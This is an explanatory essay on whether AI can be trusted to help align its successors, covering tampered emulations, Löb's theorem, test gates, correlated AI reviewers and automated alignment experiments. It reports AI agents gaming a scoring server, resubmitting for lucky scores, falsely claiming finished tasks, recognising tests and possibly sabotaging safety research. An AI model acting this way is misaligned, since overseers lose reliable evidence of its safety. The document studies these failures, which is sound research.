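Comparing AI systems is also harder than comparing compilers, because honest AI systems don't give identical answers. In Wheeler's test, compilers that haven't been tampered with produce identical output, so a single differing bit is a warning. But two honest models asked to explain a network's goals will write different explanations, and sabotage could be mistaken for ordinary variation.

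Developers could get closer to Wheeler's test by making training exactly repeatable. Another organisation could retrain the model on its own chips with the same program and data, and check that every parameter came out the same. A match would show that nobody had altered the model after training. But nobody can work out what goals a model will have by reading trillions of words of training data, the way a programmer can work out what a compiler will do by reading its source code. And if an earlier AI had poisoned the data, both training runs would produce the same poisoned model.

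### Checking a copied brain

The original brain is the closest thing an emulation has to source code, but the scan destroys it, so nobody can interview the person and the copy side by side. Before the scan, though, a volunteer could answer thousands of questions, work through difficult moral choices and memorise a private password, and the developers could keep the records from the AI that builds the copy. If the copy later gave the same answers, that would be good evidence it had the person's memories and habits.

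It would be much weaker evidence that nobody had tampered with the copy. Thompson's compiler worked normally except when it compiled two particular programs. Similarly, an altered copy might behave exactly like the original until someone asked it whether to approve a more powerful AI. The copy wouldn't have to lie, because it might not know that anyone had changed it. Old friends couldn't help much, since they would never have seen the original in that situation.

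A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Suppose an AI altered a million of them while reconstructing the brain from images. If inspectors checked a random million synapses against the images, they would have only about a 1% chance of finding an altered one. They could have a second program reconstruct the brain from the same images. But if two honest programs disagreed about one synapse in 10,000, there would be 10 billion disagreements, and the million alterations would be hard to pick out. Nobody knows how many synapses an AI would have to change to shift a person's loyalties.

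A better defence would be to make the construction repeatable. The project would keep all the original images and use a fixed, published program to turn them into an emulation. Anyone could rerun it on other computers and check that the result was identical. The AI could then tamper only with the images or the program, and people can read ordinary program code. The trained networks that trace neurons and predict how cells behave would be harder to inspect. Independent teams could train their own versions, but the results would no longer match exactly.

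Emulating animals first would do more to catch honest mistakes than sabotage, since a schemer could simply build every mouse correctly.

### Löb's theorem

An AI that reasons by proof might try to avoid these uncertainties by proving that its successor's reasoning is sound, but a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what such an AI can prove.

Let *T* be a mathematical theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Statements about *T*'s proofs can be expressed in *T* itself, because numbers can encode proofs. □*P* stands for the statement "*T* proves *P*". By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

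No consistent theory *T* of this kind can prove □*P* → *P* for every *P*, which says that whatever *T* proves is true. Let *P* be the statement 0 = 1. If *T* proved □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *L* that means "if *T* proves this sentence, then *P*". In symbols, *L* is equivalent to □*L* → *P*. Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*.

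1. By the definition of *L*, *T* proves *L* → (□*L* → *P*).
2. *T* knows that it can combine its own proofs, so it also proves □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*).
3. *T* knows that whenever it proves something, it can also prove that it has done so. This gives □*L* → □□*L*, and with step 2 it gives □*L* → □*P*.
4. Adding the assumption □*P* → *P* gives □*L* → *P*.
5. That is equivalent to *L*, so *T* has proved *L*.
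6. *T* can confirm that it has proved *L*, which gives □*L*. Step 4 then gives *P*.

### Approving a successor that reasons the same way

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem this theorem poses for self-improving AI. They wanted an AI that would approve building a very similar AI, which would approve building another, and so on, like tiles repeated across a floor.

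Suppose a parent AI takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. It considers building a cleverer child that follows the same rule. The parent can examine the child's design and prove that whenever the child takes an action *a*, *T* proves that *a* is safe, written □Safe(*a*). But to approve the child, the parent must prove that *a* is safe, written Safe(*a*).

The missing step is □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*). By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this for a particular action only if it already proves that the action is safe. The parent would therefore have to work out in advance every action the child might take and prove it safe, and a parent that could do this would have little reason to build a smarter child.

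The parent could avoid this problem by using a stronger theory than the child's. If it assumes *T* and also that everything *T* proves is true, it can approve a child that uses *T* alone. But the child has the same problem with its own successor. For ten handovers, the first AI would need ten layers of extra assumptions, and each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the same difficulty for a machine that builds a helper that uses the machine's own theory. Suppose the helper reports that it has proved *P*. The machine knows that the helper reasons correctly by the theory's rules, but it can't conclude that *P* is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows that the check will succeed.

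### What later work offered

One remedy is to let the machine act whenever it can prove that a proof of *P* exists, even if it can't derive *P*. Weaver shows that this isn't enough. For example, the machine might prove that *P* is either true or provable without proving either one, and the new rule wouldn't cover that case. His solution adds the concept of an "assertible" statement, meaning one for which someone could have a perfect justification. The resulting system proves that all its theorems are assertible. It escapes Löb's theorem because it has no general rule for getting from "*P* is assertible" to *P*.

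Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found workarounds. One adds an unknown number *k* to the AI's theory. The AI trusts a successor's proofs only while *k* is above zero, and *k* drops by one with each successor. People outside the system can suppose that *k* is as large as they like, but the AI never knows whether *k* is about to reach zero. This shows that a chain of approvals is mathematically possible, although it's a strange way for an AI to think.

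*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that most standard models of agents' knowledge and belief become inconsistent if the agents can reason about self-referring sentences. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

Another approach has agents reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. They study agents that choose the actions they would have wanted to commit to in advance, and prove that under certain conditions these agents have no reason to modify themselves. But in their simplest result, the agent chooses its whole plan at once, so it never has to trust a later decision. Another result depends on the agent believing its own decisions are good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". *Self-Reference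 in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the limit and settles for approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

Checking proofs one at a time avoids the obstacle. Someone who has checked each line of a proof of *P* doesn't need the general claim that everything *T* proves is true. People have their own reasons for believing that *T* is sound, such as a century of mathematics without a contradiction, and those reasons don't have to be theorems of *T*. Weaver finds it paradoxical that the machine must check a proof it already knows to be correct, but for people who don't trust the helper, checking every proof is a sensible precaution.

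A proof may be astronomically long even when a short argument shows that it exists, and then nobody can check it line by line. A successor that needed a proof for every action would also be limited to actions whose safety someone could state formally. These limits don't prevent the bootstrapping that AI companies plan, because the companies would approve a successor based on tests and other evidence. Löb's theorem only means that they can't replace all that evidence with a general proof.

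### Tests that a successor can anticipate

Approval by testing has mathematical limits. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider an automatic gate that decides whether to replace one program with another. Someone could write a replacement program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. Whatever the gate decides about this program will be wrong. So no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't remove this limit, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

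This is less of a problem for safety than it sounds, because people can safely miss improvements as long as the ones they accept are sound. A check that rejects every program never approves a bad one, and a check that requires a proof can be nearly as safe while approving some good programs.

Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can give firm guarantees if it runs each candidate for a limited time and chooses from a limited list, but those guarantees apply only to the score on that limited test. In one of their constructions, every update in a series raises the score while lowering true quality. A developer who saw ten generations in a row pass the same kind of test could be in this situation. To detect it, the developer would need evidence that the gate doesn't use, such as results from a test that had never been used to choose between models.

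### What people would have to trust first

A plan is strictly circular when the suspect AI supplies both the tool and the only evidence that the tool works. This would happen if a frontier model explained its own internals and a copy of it scored the explanations, or if a general-purpose AI delivered a finished emulation by a process nobody else could repeat. The most ambitious plans that rely on proofs come close, because an AI might write a model of the world too large for people to review, and a proof checker can't verify that the model is accurate.

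People can use an AI's proofs about ordinary software without already trusting the AI, as long as they write the requirements themselves. They still have to trust the proof checker, the hardware and their own statement of what they want, and they have to confine the AI while it works. They can improve all of these without knowing the AI's goals. For example, the bugs that people found this summer in Lean, a proof checker, are now fixed.

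Interpretability and emulation need more trust at the start, but they don't have to be circular either. Developers could have an older model label a newer one's features, then test the labels by intervention. An emulation project could use AI trained only on microscope images, which wouldn't know enough about people or its own situation to plant a hidden loyalty. In both cases, people would rely on what the helper can't do, which is easier to establish than what it wants. But a helper this limited may not be able to complete the work.

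In bootstrapping, each model helps align the next, so developers can't rely on later models to check the first. They need evidence that the first model either isn't scheming or couldn't sabotage the work without getting caught. That evidence could include how they trained it, how it behaved when it didn't seem to know it was being tested, and checks by systems with a different training history. They also need new evidence for each later model, because good intentions in one model don't guarantee good intentions in the next.

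Wheeler thinks it is a waste of time to complain that people trust others, because everyone in a modern society has to. He thinks the real problem is trust that nobody can independently verify. By that standard, the objection that a plan is circular is weak against proofs with short specifications, but much stronger against any plan in which a highly capable, general-purpose AI builds a mind and people judge the result by talking to it.

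## Can people catch the mistakes in safety research done by AI?

An AI with no hidden aims can still produce safety research that is wrong. If nobody notices the mistakes, people may release a dangerous model because they believe they have good evidence that it's safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this argument in detail in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They set scheming aside to examine what could go wrong even with honest AI.

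They picture bootstrapping as a chain of research agents. People begin with Agent 0, which they have confirmed isn't scheming. Many copies of it work with human researchers to align Agent 1, then produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of how likely it is that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps assess Agent 2.

The assessment could be a long formal argument, a risk report or one expert's judgement. It has to be accurate as well as reassuring. If developers estimate a 1% risk of scheming for each of a hundred models, about one should turn out to be a schemer. Because Agent 1 will help with the next assessment, people also have to estimate how well they will be able to judge Agent 1's research.

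Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about an assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong than about the agents failing to find a way to align the next model. If the agents failed to find one, people would know and could stop.

### Work that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether someone has done it correctly, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks have no such clear standard, though some are still easy to judge. For example, people rarely misjudge whether a photograph shows a bus, even though nobody can define exactly what makes it a picture of one.

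An AI's mistakes are hard to catch on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help, because they tend to make the same errors of judgement. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

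Physicists could recover from that mistake because they could keep testing, but alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful model a real chance to cause a disaster to test whether it would. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes such tasks as "unsafe to verify". Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as a model's score on honesty tests, the behaviour of smaller models that they have deliberately made misaligned, or patterns in a model's activations. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a substitute shows about the situations that matter. Combining dozens of such results into one probability and deciding which lines of research to fund are also fuzzy tasks.

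### Why an honest AI's errors could be harder to spot

People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because of training. Suppose an agent would make 100 errors in a body of research, and reviewers would notice 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' approval might remove 75 of the noticeable errors and only 2 of the others. The research would then contain 23 errors instead of 100, but reviewers would notice only 5 of them and would think the work was nearly perfect.

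AI also makes mistakes that reviewers don't expect. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could read the name. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. A reviewer might spot the file name, but models can also work out who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model could recognize a test from details no reviewer would think to check.

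Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully. Later, they may rely on concepts that people can't follow. They may also start inventing the measures that other agents try to score well on, and a flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that used it.

Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. These errors are fairly easy to catch because someone can run the code. They are worrying mainly because the models behaved worse on harder tasks.

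Many careful researchers would probably give AI research less weight if they knew it was unreliable. Ten thousand AI-written papers might then change their minds no more than a hundred human-written ones would, and the result would be wasted effort instead of a disaster. But researchers would have to know roughly how much to discount the work, and a company eager to release its next model would have a reason to discount it too little.

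### Ten studies that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how models behave, such as the "persona selection model", on which an AI assistant acts out a character it learned during training. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

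Suppose, for example, that people think a model is equally likely to be honest or scheming. They run ten studies, each of which an honest model would always pass and a schemer would pass a third of the time. If the studies are independent, each pass triples the odds that the model is honest. After ten passes, those odds are 3¹⁰ to 1, so the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in 59,000.

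Now suppose that all ten studies depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that a schemer would pass every study if it were false. A schemer's chance of passing all ten is then

0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.1,

compared with 1 for an honest model. The odds in favour of safety are only about 10 to 1, which leaves roughly a 9% chance that the model is scheming. That is more than 5,000 times the risk people would calculate if they took the studies to be independent.

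| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind hardly help, and researchers would do much better to test the assumption behind them. If they could reduce the chance that it's false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1%. They could get a similar result by basing five of the studies on one assumption and five on another, independent one.

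People checking safety research done by AI have to know what the studies have in common. Some connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same interpretability method. Others may be invisible until something changes. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, for example, every paper that had assumed this was impossible could no longer be relied on. People could ask an AI agent to choose a few key papers so that they had fewer connections to consider, but they would then be relying on its judgement about which papers mattered. Safety engineers sometimes draw networks that show which uncertainties depend on which others, but these only include connections that somebody has thought of.

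### How much AI reviewers have in common

Developers can at least measure how often AI reviewers make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with trusted ones. They made one panel of ten judges from five small open models by giving each model two different styles of prompt. The average correlation between any two judges' errors was 0.21. They used a standard formula to work out how many independent judges would provide as much information:

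*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. For this panel, the answer is about 3.5.

More capable models shared even more errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and by the formula they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Overall, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company did. An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models shared more errors, but in its tests models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers.

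The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was just 0.07, which supports using an older or weaker model as a second check. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's independent information. But the small models were wrong more often, and a majority vote of the mixed panel was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

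These figures come from judging chatbot answers, where someone knows which answer is right. For questions without known answers, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proposes looking for contradictions that several models share. The method fails if all the models consistently hold the same false belief, because there is no contradiction to find. A mistaken theory of how AI works could easily be such a belief.

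### Finding planted mistakes

Human research is not a very high standard to compare AI with. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), peer reviewers catch fewer errors than people commonly assume. In one study it describes, researchers asked for the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%.

AI can already help reviewers find mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. In all seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Such omissions could be particularly serious in safety research, since a report that leaves out a failed test may look just like a report on a model that passed everything.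 Litvak didn't count false alarms, so it's unclear how much time a person would waste checking them.

Reviewers do much better if they can see how the AI did the work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues on finding hidden flaws in the methods of AI-run research. Audits based only on the finished paper were right 53.7% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. Audits with access to the logs and code were right 81.5% of the time.

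*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built around this idea. The system records every analysis and every version of the code, and separate audit agents can search the records, repeat a calculation or trace a claim back to its evidence. Scientists working with an audit agent found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. The audit agents also discovered that, while developing a model, the research system had gained access to the data meant for testing it. The researchers went back to a version from before the mistake, blocked that access and ran the research again.

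Good records and AI auditors therefore seem likely to catch many careless errors, probably more than unaided people would. But in all these experiments, someone already knew what the mistake was. An auditor who checks that each conclusion follows from the data may find nothing wrong with a study whose basic assumption is false, especially if the auditor shares that assumption.

### Claude and the weak teacher

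Anthropic has tested whether AI can do alignment research when a computer can score the results. In the experiment, which it summarised in April 2026, the AI worked on a small version of the problem of supervising superintelligence, in which a weak model, standing in for people, has to supervise a stronger one.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment in full. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong student would get 80% right if it learned from correct answers. If the student gets 75% right after learning only from the teacher, it has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

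Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods for a task about which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Their best score was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting idea. The agents could share results and code, and nobody told them how to organise their work. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

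The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which the agents hadn't worked on. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one idea, with a simple way of scoring answers, so the trial may have been at fault. But the result also fits the agents' tendency, seen elsewhere, to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

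The agents also cheated in ways nobody on the team had predicted. They couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some agents changed a single prediction and checked whether the score went up to work out the answer. On the coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. When the team blocked one trick, the agents found others. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

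Some of the shortcuts also worked on test questions chosen to differ from the training questions. On mathematics problems, for example, the most common answer was often right in both sets. An ordinary test on unfamiliar questions would therefore not have exposed this shortcut, and the researchers recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

The experiment provides some support for Leike's claim that judging research is easier than producing it. The team spent much less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than it would have needed to invent them. But the team expects this to change if training rewards agents only for results, because such training wouldn't favor methods that people can understand.

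### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 was closer to ordinary safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had public tests. The behaviours included deception, flattering users by agreeing with them, seeking power, inventing facts and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

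For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and then tried the method on a small open model for about 30 minutes. The paper had to come first so that the agents couldn't adjust their explanation to fit the results. A separate copy of Claude checked that the code matched the paper and that the method didn't simply copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

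Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks and gave it a total of zero if it failed to improve on any one of them. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic. The top method for each failure also improved behaviour on the hidden benchmark, and the methods that the researchers then tested on larger models still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to others.

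For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours, Claude's best method beat the best human one on all seven. The methods that six people proposed for reducing deception closed 20% of the gap on average, while Claude's best methods averaged 85%. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

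Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the people couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them. Claude's figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly by about 2 points, the highest would probably look about 5 points better than it really was. This bias is too small to explain the largest gaps, but letting people revise their ideas might have changed the results substantially.

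Claude Opus 4.8 checked all 1,601 runs for cheating after they finished, including the agents' written reasoning. It found 39 cases (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the reported methods involved cheating. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic also points out that the monitor relied on agents revealing their plans in their reasoning, which future models might not do.

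The researchers then tested one step in the kind of chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

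### What the scores leave out

This is good evidence that AI can find ways to reduce a known fault when people already have a reasonable measure of it. It doesn't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, whose paper Chen and colleagues cite to explain why they chose this kind of problem. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to determine whether a method worked, so nobody had to rely on their impression of the agents' arguments.

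None of the ten failures was scheming, which has no comparable benchmark, and some other failures may be too rare or too new to have one. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable. They suggest training a model to predict the faults of each new generation of models from those of earlier ones, so that people could design tests in advance. This might work for faults that develop gradually, but less well for a fault that first appears in a model clever enough to hide it.

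People still have to decide what to measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates designing benchmarks from running experiments with them. Designing a good benchmark is closer to theoretical research because progress is hard to judge. He also says AI research could make things worse if people are better at building aligned models than at measuring alignment. Choosing whichever method scored highest could then give them a less aligned model than following their own best guess.

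Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how this might happen. It got a perfect score on Anthropic's alignment tests, partly by recognising them, so an agent trying to improve that score would have had nothing left to do. An agent working on an earlier model might have found that the quickest way to improve its score was to teach it to recognise tests. When Chen and colleagues used Sonnet 5 to train Opus 4.8, they tried to prevent this by rejecting any method that made the model more aware that it was being tested. They could do so because someone had already discovered the problem and found a way to measure it.

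### Training AI to make better judgements

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do fuzzy tasks reliably, even when people can't grade the results. They consider two ways to achieve this and think both have serious unsolved problems.

Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can mark, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they might want an agent that can design an experiment to show whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which also requires understanding why models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't easily find out whether the skill has carried over, because they can't mark the agent's experiment designs.

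Some people expect the problem to go away as companies train models on more kinds of work, because models already write well even though good writing is hard to define. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can reliably tell whether they like a piece of writing, so models' success at it shows little about tasks on which people's judgments are misleading. To rely on skills carrying over to those tasks, developers would need a theory that predicts when they will, or a better way of judging the final task.

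Anthropic's April experiment was partly an attempt to help with this. If a strong model could learn more from a weak teacher than the teacher knew, the same methods might teach agents to judge research better than the people training them can. The methods would have to work across many subjects, and the agents' best ideas haven't yet done so.

The other possibility is scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI on work they couldn't judge unaided. Most proposals break a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AIs argue for opposite answers until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single point, and a person judges only that point.

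Breaking up the question doesn't remove the need for judgement. A person assessing a safety argument might have to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model shows about a much larger one, and experts could easily disagree about that. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in alignment research.

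It's also hard to put the answers back together. A mathematical conclusion is true if its premises are true and every step is valid, but each part of a safety assessment gives a probability, and these probabilities may depend on each other. People could judge all ten studies in the earlier example correctly and still underestimate the risk by a factor of 5,000. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods of scalable oversight have no satisfactory way to handle this.

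### Tests with known answers

Carlsmith would automate the research that people can check and then use it to help with the rest, so it matters whether AI that is reliable on the first kind of research is also reliable on the second. Researchers can study this using questions whose answers are hard to judge but already known to someone.

Such questions can come from research that people finished after a model's training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and early results from the middle of a completed project and comparing how they continue with what human researchers did. For example, researchers could show an agent the original perfect score from the Sonnet 4.5 tests and ask how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave if it didn't think anyone was testing it. Anthropic found that the score was misleading, so an agent that confidently answered "almost never"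 would be making the kind of mistake that could ruin a safety assessment. Researchers would need many such cases, because one would prove little.

They could separately test how well agents combine evidence by asking them to forecast groups of related events. An agent might be good at predicting whether each of ten companies will go bankrupt but badly underestimate the chance that they all will, because it overlooks the possibility of a recession. This test has clear answers and measures the skill needed to assess the ten studies together.

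Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses AI to look for them. This would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review. Another proposal has an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain its main lessons. Researchers could score the new studies by whether a different agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would have much less to read and fewer connections to consider, but the new studies would repeat any mistake that ran through the whole collection.

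Human reviewers need testing too. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a plan to give safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them about the faults. If they missed fairly simple flaws, it would be unreasonable to expect them to find subtle ones. The plan's author now thinks it mostly wouldn't work in its current form, though a similar experiment might.

Failing any of these tests would be a strong reason not to rely on AI for a safety assessment, but passing them would be harder to interpret. The tests use finished projects whose answers people have already found, so they leave out the mistakes that everyone in the field is still making. Those answers also come from models weak enough to study safely. An agent could do well on every past case and still misjudge the first model that behaves differently because it is more capable than the people and agents assessing it.

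## Will useful AI arrive before dangerous AI, and with enough time?

AI good enough to do safety research has to arrive before AI that could take over, and people need enough time in between to use it. Carlsmith calls this period the "sweet spot", when AI could greatly improve safety if people manage to draw on its abilities, but couldn't disempower humanity because people have taken enough precautions.

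How dangerous a model is depends on the precautions around it as well as its abilities. A model that could escape from a badly secured data centre may be harmless in a well-secured one, so better security and monitoring make the sweet spot longer, and AI can help with both. The sweet spot may also come at different times for different jobs. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help people coordinate before it can do alignment research. The sweet spot for computer security may already be here. Pachocki writes that people are "in a narrow window" when they can use the best models to make critical systems much more secure.

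Two feedback loops determine how long the period between useful and dangerous AI lasts. In the capability loop, AI helps build more capable AI, which is better at building the next model. In the safety loop, people use AI that is already safe to extend their safety range, then use the more capable AI inside that range to extend it further. They can also use safe AI to make capability restraint easier.

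Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research four times as fast. In one year, a company would make what used to be ten years of progress on capabilities and four on safety. If the two had been level at the start of that year, safety would end it six years behind, even though safety research had sped up.

Carlsmith lists several reasons the sweet spot might not help. There would be no sweet spot if every AI able to help a great deal could also take over. It could pass too quickly to matter. Or it could last long enough, but people might be unable to get the AI to do its best work on safety. Even a long sweet spot would end if people built superintelligence, which Carlsmith doubts precautions alone could contain. People would then depend on AI choosing not to take over, so they would need good evidence about its motives by that point.

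### Which research speeds up more

Companies can easily measure progress on capabilities. They can check whether a model passes a coding test, and customers will pay more for a better model. There is no comparable measure of scheming. Pachocki adds that today's training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two tests that fit this pattern. In one, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

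The other test measures research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done next, with another Claude model judging the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 cases where the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Judgement is therefore improving too, but more slowly and from a lower level.

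One reply is that capabilities researchers also need judgement to decide which experiments are worth running and which results to trust. Companies have a strong commercial reason to teach AI this judgement, and alignment researchers could then use the same AI. If nobody manages to teach AI this judgement, capabilities research should slow down as well.

The reply is weaker if capabilities research needs little judgement. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is already good at this kind of work. Alignment researchers can do some of their work the same way, but they can't safely wait to see what happens when a model gets the chance to take over. A scheming AI might also do honest work on capabilities and sabotage only the safety research.

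A shortage of computing power could favour safety. If capabilities research needs more computing power than alignment research does, an abundance of AI researchers would help alignment more than capabilities. OpenAI expects that computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease. But according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI development at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

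Companies could also make capabilities research depend on safety research by refusing to build more capable models until they can monitor them. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more. If companies keep to such a policy, slow safety research will slow capabilities too, but a company that doesn't can move ahead of the others.

### The part of a project that AI can't hurry

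If a fifth of a project can't be sped up, no amount of AI labour can make the whole project more than five times as fast, because that fifth still takes as long as before. More generally, suppose a share *s* of the work stays at its old speed and AI does the rest *k* times as fast. The whole project then goes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, but without the assumption that AI does its part instantly. With *s* at one fifth, AI that works 10 times as fast makes the project about 3.6 times as fast, and AI that works 100 times as fast makes it about 4.8 times as fast.

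The three tools differ in how much of the work has to wait for something other than thought. Nobody has measured these shares, so the ones below are only illustrations:

| Project | Share AI can't speed up | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulating a brain | 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Understanding models through experiments | 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
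| Proving software correct | 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 50 |

Brain emulation has the largest fixed share because its laboratory steps are slow. In experiments on models, people have to wait for training runs to finish and then interpret the results. Work on proofs happens almost entirely on a computer, and people mainly have to write and check the specification.

Increasing AI labour from 10 to 100 times human speed makes the proofs four times as fast but hardly speeds up emulation. Waiting for faster AI may therefore do little for a plan that depends on emulation. More microscopes would help more, as would a method that needs fewer measurements, which AI might discover.

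The 2% fixed share for proofs applies only to software whose requirements people can state. A proof about how an AI would affect a hospital needs a model of the hospital, and somebody has to collect the data for that model. The fixed share for such a proof could be closer to the share for emulation.

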